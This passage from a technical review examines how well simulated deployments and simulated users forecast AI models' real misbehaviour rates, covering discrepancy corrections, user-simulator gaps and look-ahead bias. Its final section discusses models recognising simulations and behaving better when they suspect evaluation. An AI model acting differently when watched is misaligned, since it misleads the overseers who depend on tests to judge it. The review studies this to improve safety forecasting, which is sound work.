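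The problem would come back if a developer added a setting to tune. For example, if a tool simulator had a parameter for how often searches silently return old pages, raising it might increase the simulated rate of fabricated facts until it matched the logs, even if the real cause was the software that generated the responses. Williams and colleagues came closest to such tuning with the prompts for their tool simulator. AI agents revised these prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator stricter. Such a prompt is a tuning parameter with no true value, and the agents chose it based on how real the output looked, not how often the model misbehaved.

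The same study contains a simple version of ρ and δ, but in the baseline and not in the replay. To turn scores on the older tests into forecasts, the team fitted a straight line for each category:

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

Here α corresponds to ρ, since it rescales the simulator's output, and β is a discrepancy that is the same for every model. Each line has two unknowns and only three data points, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. As a result, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were sometimes very inaccurate. For help with non-violent crime, the failure rate on the tests had fallen from 7.7% to zero, so the line forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay forecast 12.0 without any fitted correction.

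No published study appears to have fitted the full Kennedy-O'Hagan model, with hidden parameters, a prior distribution for δ and a joint posterior for both, to a simulated AI deployment. A developer would have to decide how the discrepancies in different categories are related. Hate and harassment could plausibly share an error, for example, but there is no obvious distance between harassment and calculator hacking to use in a Gaussian process.

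### Carrying a correction over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

The simplest use of a measured δ is to correct the next forecast. Before GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI could have replayed GPT-5.2 on its own logs and compared the result with GPT-5.2's real rates. It could then have multiplied each GPT-5.4 forecast by the ratio:

corrected forecast = r(5.4 → 5.2) × r(5.2) / r(5.2 → 5.2)

This is the same as multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the other model's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's. It assumes that the environment distorts both models' rates equally. OpenAI's later practice of comparing simulations with each other relies on the same assumption.

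Williams and colleagues did not publish this test, but they give the rates needed for nine disallowed-content categories. For each launch, their table has a pair of simulated rates. The second is the forecast for the new model. The caption does not define the first, but it is apparently the old model replayed on its own logs. The corrected forecasts and errors below are new arithmetic on those published rates, which are per 100,000 responses:

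| Category | Real rate | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 1.74× | 1.17× |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 1.55× | 1.25× |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.49× | 1.20× |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 1.19× | 1.01× |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.54× | 3.54× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 1.56× | 1.58× |
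| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 1.00× | 1.05× |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 1.20× | 1.35× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 1.05× | 1.42× |

The correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The geometric mean error falls from 1.48× to 1.39×. Assuming that GPT-5.2's real rates would continue gives a mean error of 1.65×, so across these nine categories the replay is more accurate on average than that baseline, with or without the correction.

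The improvement from the correction is too small to be convincing. Most of it comes from harassment, and without that category the typical error falls only from 1.45× to 1.42×. Assuming the real and simulated rates each came from about 200,000 conversations, harassment is also the only category where GPT-5.2's environment error was clearly larger than noise. The simulated rate was 37.6 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0, a gap of more than two standard errors. In the other categories, the correction may mostly have added noise from GPT-5.2's data to the forecast for GPT-5.4.

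A Bayesian version would reduce this noise by shrinking each correction towards zero, with more shrinkage where the counts are small. If the prior for δ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.27, which makes the median environment error 1.2×, the harassment correction keeps about three quarters of its size on the log scale and the self-harm correction keeps less than a third. The typical error is then 1.43×, between the other two results. Nine categories and one launch are too few to show which version is best.

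Correcting instead for the whole of the last forecast's error, without replaying the old model on its own logs, would have made the GPT-5.4 forecasts worse in eight of the nine categories and raised the typical error to about 2.5×. This correction multiplies each GPT-5.4 forecast by the ratio of GPT-5.2's real rate to the rate forecast for it. For self-harm, replay on GPT-5.1's logs had forecast 1.3 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, and the real rate was 5.0. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.4 gives a forecast of 21 per 100,000, when the real rate was 3.7.

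When GPT-5.2 was replayed on its own logs, its self-harm rate was 6.2, close to the real 5.0, so its environment was not the main reason for the earlier miss. Across the nine categories, the environment typically put rates off by a factor of 1.2, while switching from GPT-5.2's own logs to GPT-5.1's typically changed the simulated rates by a factor of 2.0. The prefixes therefore seem to have mattered more than the environment for this launch, the opposite of what Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4's largest errors. Chance explains some of the difference in the rarest categories, and the team may have changed its software between the two replays.

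## How far do simulated users depart from real ones?

Unlike a replay, a simulated user has to predict how a person would react at each turn. In 2026, several teams measured the resulting errors by comparing simulated users with people.

### People in the simulated customer's place

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people. Each person got a written task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

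Their User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and the sixth compares their ratings of the agent. Each behavioural score averages several simple measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, it scores

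100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, against a practical ceiling of 92.7 from comparing the groups of people with one another. Communication style was the weakest area for most models. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

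Simulated customers also made the agent's job easier, because they volunteered details early and stayed cooperative when it made mistakes. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

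The simulators' ratings were also too positive. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its scores were higher by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and 18% of the scale for its overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The human participants were paid to play a role, so they are an imperfect reference for real customers. A participant told to book a flight, for example, cannot lose interest in the trip as a real customer might. The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not followed the task with reasonable effort, which may have removed some realistic impatience. The study therefore measures the gap between simulated users and human role-players, and the gap between simulated users and real customers could be larger.

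### Real coding and writing users

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations with real users from WildChat and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. Each of 24 simulators then simulated users with the same goals in new conversations with a fixed assistant.

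To compare behaviour, a language model described how the user acted in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The researchers converted these descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where p and q are the shares of real and simulated conversations in a cluster, and m is the average of the two. It is zero when the shares match in every cluster.

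| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

UserLM-8b is a small model trained on WildChat users' messages. Its training data overlap with the test, so its scores are probably flattering.

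On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some of the harder behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative. It did not reproduce terse, businesslike messages or blunt orders, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely write.

Simulating users with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, chosen at random for each conversation, closed about 9% of the gap between the better simulator and the real-user baseline on coding, and under 2% on writing. Mixing two similar simulators did not help. Mixing changes how often each behaviour occurs, but it cannot produce a behaviour missing from both simulators.

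Some of the measured gap may come from the difference in assistants. The WildChat users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer model, so they were reacting to different answers. That would hardly explain the extra greetings, though.

### Too much interest

Simulators also overestimate how often people act. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the behaviour of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The users' logs cover three months and 2.12 million interactions, including likes, purchases and conversations with customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. The models consistently predicted too many actions, and their simulated customers were too polite when dissatisfied.

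In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced this bias by training small models to reason about a user before predicting an action. A larger model wrote the example reasoning, which covered the user's profile, recent behaviour and mood, how well the content suited them, and whether the decision looked deliberate or random. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to the user's real action.

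Training on 9,881 of these examples raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 30.8 to 41.4 and made the model predict fewer positive actions. Without the reasoning, the same examples raised the score only to 31.6. The test users were new to the model but came from the same platform and three-month period as the training data, so the improvement may not carry over to other products.

In the matchmaking sales logs that Chen studied, simulated customers showed more interest than real ones, especially when the real customer never paid. At three points in each conversation, a simulated customer read the real history and wrote the next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Across 374 conversations, the simulated messages averaged 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, and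 0.40 points higher for those who did not.

Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, but their simulated counterparts did so in only 13.5%. The simulated non-buyers spent more time considering the offer, for instance by asking about the price, but did not buy more often. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated like this in 75% of their replies, compared with 45% for real customers, so a test with simulated customers would make pitching look more effective than it is.

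Chen's test returns to the real history before every message, which gives errors no chance to build up. In a full simulation, each wrong message changes the rest of the conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that the error in an agent's expected total reward is at most

R × d × H(H + 1) / 2

Here H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and d is the simulator's error per turn, which is the sum of the differences between its probabilities and real users' probabilities for every possible next message. Doubling the conversation from ten turns to twenty raises the last factor from 55 to 210. This is a worst case, and many errors will matter less, but a simulator that passes a one-message test could still be badly wrong over a long conversation.

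### What a setting can and cannot remove

Chen also told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested, perfunctory or impatient. This cut the average error to about a fifth. But the difference in error between non-buyers and buyers only fell from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations, because the instruction mostly made simulated buyers too reluctant.

A patience setting that affects everyone equally has the same limitation. Lowering every customer's interest by 0.25 steps would change the errors of +0.09 and +0.40 to −0.16 and +0.15. With equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers, the average error would be almost zero, but the simulation would still be wrong for both groups. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms, the setting is θ and the remaining errors belong to δ. A developer could not write this δ as a function of the control inputs, because nobody knows during a conversation whether the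 customer will buy.

Tuning a setting works when one of its values gives the right behaviour under all the conditions that matter. In the invented example of impatient users, no single leaving probability could reproduce the real leaving rate at every turn, but an equal mix of a patient and an impatient persona would. The mix would remove the discrepancy by giving the simulator the right structure. However, no mix of personas will produce three-word messages if every persona writes in full sentences.

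In the Kuaishou data, Chen, Xu and colleagues found that real users' behaviour separated clearly by person, while simulated users' behaviour overlapped heavily. A higher temperature would make every simulated user's wording more random, but it probably would not give them the consistent differences that separate real people.

Settings can also interfere with one another. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote a persona prompt based on its findings and tested it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. In the prompt, the team told the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

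| Measurement | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The first two measurements improved and the other three got worse. The score for reactions to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and the whole index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt in a small experiment, so another might score higher.

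Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found more benefit from personas. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and compared each copy with the untrained original on tasks from real chats. The copy trained with a plain role-playing model won 55.4% of comparisons, and the copy trained with a version that used real opening messages and personas won 61.3%. The copy trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 68.4%. Using a larger role-playing model made no clear difference.

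The tasks came from WildChat, which also supplied the fine-tuning messages, so that comparison may favour the fine-tuned simulator. But the ranking was the same in a study with 283 people. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. Fine-tuning changes the simulator itself, so it can produce behaviour that no available setting would.

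### Scoring several statistics at once

A simulation can match users' average behavior and still get their reactions wrong. Suppose an agent makes an error in a quarter of its turns. Real users complain after 60% of the errors and after 20% of the other turns, so they complain 30% of the time overall. A simulated user that complains at random 30% of the time matches that average. If a better model makes errors in only 5% of its turns, real complaints fall to 22%, but simulated complaints stay at 30%. A developer who tuned the simulated complaint rate to the old model's logs would miss the improvement.

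Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, measure this kind of reaction directly. They subtract the rate of negative responses after ordinary turns from the rate after errors, which gives 40 points for the real users in this example and zero for the simulated one. They combine this with three other comparisons between simulated and real populations:

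- the mix of actions, such as reporting a bug or adding a request
- the pace and style of conversations, including their length
- the share of task information that comes from the user instead of the agent

They also check whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner, and whether simulated feedback ranks agents in the same order as real feedback. The scores can mislead, because a simulated user that complains at random would still get 80 out of 100 for its reactions to errors.

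To test the measures, the researchers introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work, favouring one agent or stopping early. They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set reliably fell. Their own set detected all ten, three earlier sets detected five or six, and the behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon index detected none. The researchers chose both the faults and the new measures, so detecting all ten is less impressive than it sounds. Some detections were also weak. The measure that detected early stopping scored the normal simulation higher in only 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

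Early stopping shows how tuning on one average can go wrong. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people did, so cutting their sessions short brought conversation length closer to reality. It also brought the mix of actions closer and raised the population scores. But the simulated users now left before checking the work or asking for corrections. A developer who tuned patience to match conversation length could introduce the same fault.

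Approval of broken work was also hard to detect with population statistics. When up to half of the conversations in a sample had this fault, none of the new population measures distinguished the sample from a normal one better than chance. They did so only when every conversation had the fault.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied their measures to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on products such as web apps and games. One simulator, built on the model Sonnet 5, scored 87 for population behaviour and 83 for fidelity to individual users, but ranking agents by its feedback put about 10 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The best simulator for ranking agents got about 6 pairs wrong, although it scored lower on both measures. The reference order came from a language model's labels of real users' reactions, so it may also contain errors.

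Simulated users can volunteer technical details that real users leave out. In the transcripts, a real user complained that an app was "just like not updating", while a simulated user with the same project named the faulty function calls and the file to fix. That simulated user was built on GPT-5.6 Terra, and users simulated with this model included code in their messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did. An agent tested with them gets debugging help that most real users would not give.

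### When simulators agree

A developer without real logs might run several simulators and trust the results they agree on. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this idea with opinion surveys. It had six language models from four families answer 60 questions as residents of 12 countries, then compared the share choosing each answer with real survey results.

The error of simulator s has two parts:

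error of s = b + iₛ

All six simulators share the error b, and each also has its own error iₛ, which averages zero across the six. Disagreement between simulators depends only on iₛ, so it doesn't reveal the size of b. For example, if the six predict that between 18% and 22% of users will leave, and 30% actually do, their predictions are close together but all at least 8 percentage points too low.

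In the surveys, the simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so disagreement between them was only a modest sign that an estimate was wrong. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points. Given one wrong estimate and one acceptable one, the simulators disagreed more about the wrong one 71% of the time.

The figure rose to 87% for differences between two countries. About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's estimate from another's. OpenAI relies on the same kind of cancellation when it compares two replays. This could fail with simulated users, because the excess interest that Chen measured would favour whichever candidate model pitched harder.

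Zerhoudi also used data from seven countries to estimate the shared error for each answer, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. The spread among the simulators' estimates did not change, because the correction moved them all by the same amount. This correction is a simple discrepancy term that is constant across countries. Estimating it required human answers, because running more simulators could not have revealed the shared error.

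Simulated users may share errors because developers train most chat models in similar ways. Chen suggests that this training rewards helpful, engaged conversation and includes few examples of people losing interest. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a small Qwen model was closer to real users on writing tasks before this kind of training than after it.

Answering a survey question is much simpler than taking part in a conversation, so the 58% may not apply to chatbot users. In a small additional test, Zerhoudi compared simulators with people whom someone had tried to persuade to donate to charity. Every simulator overstated how engaged the people were, and the errors were so uniform that Zerhoudi could not test whether disagreement among the simulators would have exposed them.

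## Does a correction learned from one model's logs hold for the next model?

Zerhoudi's correction worked for new countries because the simulators made similar errors everywhere. To correct a release forecast this way, a developer needs the simulator to make similar errors for the previous model and the new one, which no real user has tried.

In a physical calibration, δ depends on conditions that the experimenters recorded, such as the distance from the plant at Tomsk. Many of the predictions there lie between measured points. In a simulated deployment, the model m is also a condition, so the discrepancy is δ(x, m). The logs provide information about δ for the old model, but the forecast requires δ for the candidate. More conversations with the old model would still cover only one value of m.

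A Gaussian process could treat m like any other condition if the developer knew how strongly δ is correlated between models. Suppose δ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and is known to be +10 points for the old model. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected δ for the candidate is +9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5, it is +5 points, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a single model's logs.

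The correlation could be weak if the candidate does things the old model never did, if users react differently to it, or if it detects that it is in a simulation.

### Labels that describe the old agent

Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who becomes frustrated. In a common method, a language model reads each finished conversation in a deployed agent's logs and labels it, for example as "ends up frustrated". The developers then train a simulator to write the user's messages given the label, and choose a label when they test a new agent.

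Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues at Google (2026) show in *Controllable User Simulation* that such labels partly describe the old agent. A user labelled "frustrated" may have become so because the old agent's answers were unhelpful. A simulated user given that label will become angry with a new agent even if its answers are perfect. They call this look-ahead bias, because the label carries information from the end of a conversation into its earlier turns.

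Their main example is a shopping agent that recommends one of two items. Real users buy item 1 in 80% of cases and item 0 in 20%. The old agent recommended each item half of the time, so half of the logged conversations have the label "purchase". The simulator therefore makes half of its users buyers before the agent has recommended anything, and they buy whichever item it recommends:

| Agent and recommendation | Real purchases | Simulated purchases |
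|---|---|---|
| Old agent, item 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Old agent, item 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Old agent, overall | 50% | 50% |
| New agent, always item 1 | 80% | 50% |

The overall rate for the old agent is exactly right, so a developer who compared only the averages would apply no correction. The forecast for the new agent would then be 30 points too low.

A correction for each item would work better. Compared with the logs, the simulator is 30 points too low for item 1 and 30 points too high for item 0. Adding 30 points for item 1 gives the correct 80% for the new agent, because people's reactions to an item don't depend on which agent recommended it. Corrections can therefore carry over more reliably when the developer records what the agent did as a control input.

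Tennenholtz and colleagues derive the general error. For any conversation, the ratio of its simulated probability to its real probability is the average, over the labels it might receive, of

∏ P(label | conversation before the agent's reply) / P(label | conversation including the reply)

The product has one factor for each of the agent's replies, and all the probabilities come from the old agent's logs. If the replies don't affect the label, every factor is 1 and there is no bias. For a purchase of item 1, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the simulation contains too few of these purchases.

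### Errors that multiply over a conversation

A developer might try to repair the simulation by weighting each simulated conversation. For each user message, the developer would divide its frequency in real conversations with that label and the new agent by its frequency in the simulation. The conversation's weight is the product of these ratios, and the average weight is 1.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that these weights can become very uneven. If each turn's ratio has a variance of at least η, whatever happened earlier, then after T turns the variance of the weight is at least

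(1 + η)^T − 1

In their example, users make request A or request B equally often, and the label is "success". The old agent succeeds with 100% of As and 50% of Bs, so A makes up two thirds of its successes. The new agent succeeds with 50% of As and 10% of Bs, so A makes up five sixths of its successes. Dividing each request's new share by its old share gives weights of 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, with a variance of 0.125.

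If every turn were like that one, the variance would be at least 2.2 after ten turns and 9.5 after twenty. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted conversations are worth n / (1 + variance) unweighted ones, so 1,000 simulated twenty-turn conversations would be worth at most about 95 unweighted ones.

The variance grows only if the new agent changes the mix of users who end up with the label, although the researchers say that any change of agent guarantees this growth. If the new agent succeeded with 50% of As and 25% of Bs, for example, A would still make up two thirds of the successes, and every weight would be 1.

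### Three remedies

The Google team proposes three ways to train the simulator:

- Use only labels fixed before the conversation, such as the user's initial goal or familiarity with computers.
- Replace the single label with a state, such as the user's current mood, that the simulator updates at each turn from the conversation so far.
- Give the simulator a description of the agent it will talk to, such as the agent's system prompt.

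The first remedy is hard to apply because developers often have to infer users' traits from finished conversations. If the old agent annoyed a user, an annotator might record "easily frustrated" as a permanent trait.

To test the remedies, the researchers used conversations between footwear shoppers and assistants with different styles. They trained simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested them on four others. With an extremely terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message, while a simulator trained with ordinary labels wrote 25.4. With a verbose, academic assistant, real users wrote 12.0 words and the simulator wrote 8.8.

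A correction learned from one of these assistants would fail on the other. Multiplying the simulator's output by 12.0 / 8.8 makes it exactly right for the verbose assistant. For the terse one, the same factor raises the simulated length from 25.4 words to 34.6, about three times the real length.

The simulator that combined an updated state with a description of the agent wrote 11.8 words for the terse assistant and 12.1 for the verbose one. It also reproduced how much users differ. In conversations of six or more turns, its variance in total user words was 1.07 times the real variance, compared with 1.44 times for the simulator that used only the updated state and 7.19 times for the ordinary simulator. Word counts check the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem concerns the weights.

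The results on WildChat were less impressive. The simulator with an updated state corrected most of the error in conversation length, averaging 4.8 turns, compared with 4.3 for real users and 7.4 for the simulator with whole-conversation labels. But it corrected very little of the error in how often users refined their requests step by step. Real users did this in 48.4% of conversations, compared with 28.7% for the simulator with whole-conversation labels and 30.2% for the one with an updated state.

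An updated state also gives the developer less control, since nobody can order the conversation to end in frustration. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore let the developer set a starting mood and a rule for how quickly it worsens. They ran 500 conversations with each of the four new assistants and counted how often the user became frustrated:

| Assistant | Real users | "Ends frustrated" label | Average patience rule | Low patience rule |
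|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the label, about three quarters of users became frustrated whatever the assistant did, so the test could not compare assistants. With the average rule, the rates were within five points of the real ones. The low-patience results are plausible, but the researchers had no separate data on impatient people to check them against.

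### Actions missing from the logs

The correction for each item works only if the old agent recommended both items. If it had never recommended item 1, the logs would contain no purchases of item 1 to compare with the simulation.

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for companies that choose their actions with a simulator fitted to past records. In one example, a shop always orders the same quantity and sells out, so its records don't show whether a larger order would have sold too.

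Refitting the simulator to new records does not help if the shop never changes its order. A model that estimates each action's result separately updates its estimates only for actions the shop has taken, and keeps the simulator's original values for the rest, even if they are now wrong. The shop then keeps avoiding an action because of an outdated estimate, and never collects the data that would correct it. The Amazon team calls this lock-in.

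They prove that the resulting loss can grow with the square of time. Suppose a support assistant always answers immediately, and asking a clarifying question first would initially be worth 10 points less per week. Each week of immediate answers makes users a little more willing to be asked questions, which raises the value of asking by 1 point. The value of immediate answers stays the same, so the logs show no change.

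After week 10, asking would be better. In this example, users' willingness stops rising once the assistant starts asking, so the best time to start is halfway between week 10 and the end. Over 50 weeks, the assistant should start at week 30 and gain 20 points a week for 20 weeks, or 400 points. Over 90 weeks, it should start at week 50 and gain 40 points a week for 40 weeks, or 1,600 points. An assistant that never asks misses these gains, however often its developer refits the simulator.

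This specially built case proves only that such losses are possible. In practice, users' willingness to answer questions would eventually level off, and the loss would then grow in proportion to time.

A simulator with more structure can sometimes predict how users will respond to an action the old model never took. Suppose a developer knows that 10% of patient users and 50% of impatient users leave after a wrong answer. If 30% of all users leave, half of them must be impatient. If the developer also knows that 5% of patient users and 40% of impatient users would leave after a clarifying question, they can forecast that 22.5% of all users would leave after one, even though the old model never asked any.

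Parikh and colleagues show that this works exactly when the actions in the logs provide enough independent equations to determine the share of each type of user. With a third type of user, the single leaving rate would no longer be enough. Their theorem also assumes that the developer knows how each type responds to each action, including the untried ones. In a simulated deployment, these responses are usually the calibration parameters that nobody can observe.

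### When an experiment beats refitting

The other option is to try the missing action on some real users. An experiment, as the Amazon team uses the term, runs on a random sample of users for a fixed period, with a limit on the expected loss, which the operator calculates in the simulator beforehand. Everyone outside the sample continues as before.

Randomising in advance also keeps the results easy to interpret. If software instead sends more users to whichever action has done well so far, a simple average of the outcomes can be biased, and the analyst then has to divide each outcome by the probability that the user received that action.

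Testing for a hidden change causes some expected loss even when nothing has changed. Suppose trying a worse action once loses at least p. Parikh and colleagues prove that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a hidden change must have an expected loss of at least (0.80 − 0.05)p, or 0.75p, when there is no change. Real tests usually lose much more than this minimum because noisy outcomes require many trials.

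The team compared strategies in a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. Each machine could receive one of six order quantities, and demand shifted at some or all of the locations. The hardest shifts to detect were increases in demand at machines that were already selling out. They compared each strategy's profit with the profit from never refitting the simulator.

When unsold stock cost little, no strategy gained more than about 3%. When it cost a lot and demand shifted at only a few locations, passive refitting did best after a hidden shift, gaining 12% to 18% at all but the slowest speed. This version of refitting was given how each type of demand affects sales, so it could infer the best order from the existing records.

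Experiments helped most when mistakes were expensive and the shift was widespread. After hidden shifts, their median gain was 72%, compared with 51% for passive refitting. Two other strategies could try different orders at any machine on any day. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best given the evidence so far, gained 50%, and the other strategy gained 35%.

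The advantage of experiments over refitting depended on how fast the shift happened. It was 21% when half of the shift took about 23 days, 10% when half took about 69 days, and at most 5% at the other speeds. Refitting could keep up with slower shifts, and faster ones were soon over. In a smaller fleet where the shift reversed every 256 days, the advantage fell to 2%.

When nothing had changed and mistakes were expensive, experiments usually cost about 2% of profit. Thompson sampling lost 87% to 96% of profit because it kept trying bad orders on every machine.

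The comparison somewhat favours experiments, because the researchers tuned them on nine of the 25 scenarios in each group, while each exploring strategy used one setting throughout. The simulator helped decide whether to run a test and estimate how much it might cost, but tests chosen for their simulated benefit did no better than random ones.

For an AI release, the equivalent experiment would give the candidate model to a random sample of users for a limited time. The developer would then have real data about the new model instead of having to extrapolate from the old one. But the trial would expose people to the misbehaviour that the simulation was meant to forecast, and it would provide little information about rare failures. If a misbehaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses, a trial with 10,000 responses would contain 0.1 cases on average.

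### Users who misjudge the model

Logs can also conceal how users judge what they receive. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two assistants whose answers either help or don't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model this person as a learner who uses Thompson sampling but may misperceive the results. If an assistant helps with probability μ, the user experiences a success rate of

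ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

where u is the chance of recognising a helpful answer and v is the chance of mistaking an unhelpful answer for a helpful one.

A user who overlooks half of the helpful answers has u = 0.5 and v = 0. To this user, assistants that help 80% and 40% of the time seem to help 40% and 20% of the time. An unbiased user whose assistants do help 40% and 20% of the time makes each choice with the same probability as the biased user. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the choices can tell these two users apart better than guessing, however long it observes them.

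The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a new model. If the next assistant always helps, the success rate will be 100% with the unbiased user and 50% with the biased user.

The theorem assumes that both users start with the same beliefs, that each result is either a success or a failure, and that the observer sees only the choices. If a developer also graded the answers and found that the assistants helped 80% and 40% of the time, the unbiased explanation would no longer fit. The theorem is still relevant to many usage logs because they contain no reliable measure of whether an answer helped.

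Experiments reveal some user biases but not others. Biechy and colleagues suggest exposing a user to a series of deliberate failures from one assistant. An unbiased user will eventually abandon the assistant, but a user with confirmation bias, who discounts failures more the more they trust it, will probably stay. They prove that a long enough series can tell these users apart if their initial trust is high enough. The test does not identify a user who overlooks helpful answers, because that user perceives failures correctly. Whether ordinary logs can reveal confirmation bias is still an open question.

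### Models that notice the simulation

If a candidate model behaves better when it recognises a simulation, the size of the discrepancy depends on how well it recognises simulations and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use. They also used monitors to find reasoning in which GPT-5.2 said it was being evaluated, or thought about how someone was overseeing or grading it.

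| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Reasoning that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

When the team replayed GPT-5.2 on its own logs, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The classifier therefore flagged at most about 14% of the replays. Most of the traditional tests were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations the classifier flagged came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

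These figures give a rough estimate of the discrepancy. Suppose a model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests and misbehaves at rate b in all others. If it classifies 5.4% of real conversations and 14% of replays as tests, it misbehaves at a rate of 0.946b in real use and 0.86b in replays. The replays therefore underestimate the real rate by a factor of only 1.1. A traditional test that the model recognises 98.9% of the time underestimates it by a factor of 86.

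The correction would not hold for a model that was better at recognising replays. If the next model recognised half of them but still mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, its forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.9. The old correction of 1.1 would leave most of that error.

The GPT-5.2 result also leaves out one possible clue, because the model was continuing conversations it had written itself. In a release forecast, the candidate continues another model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

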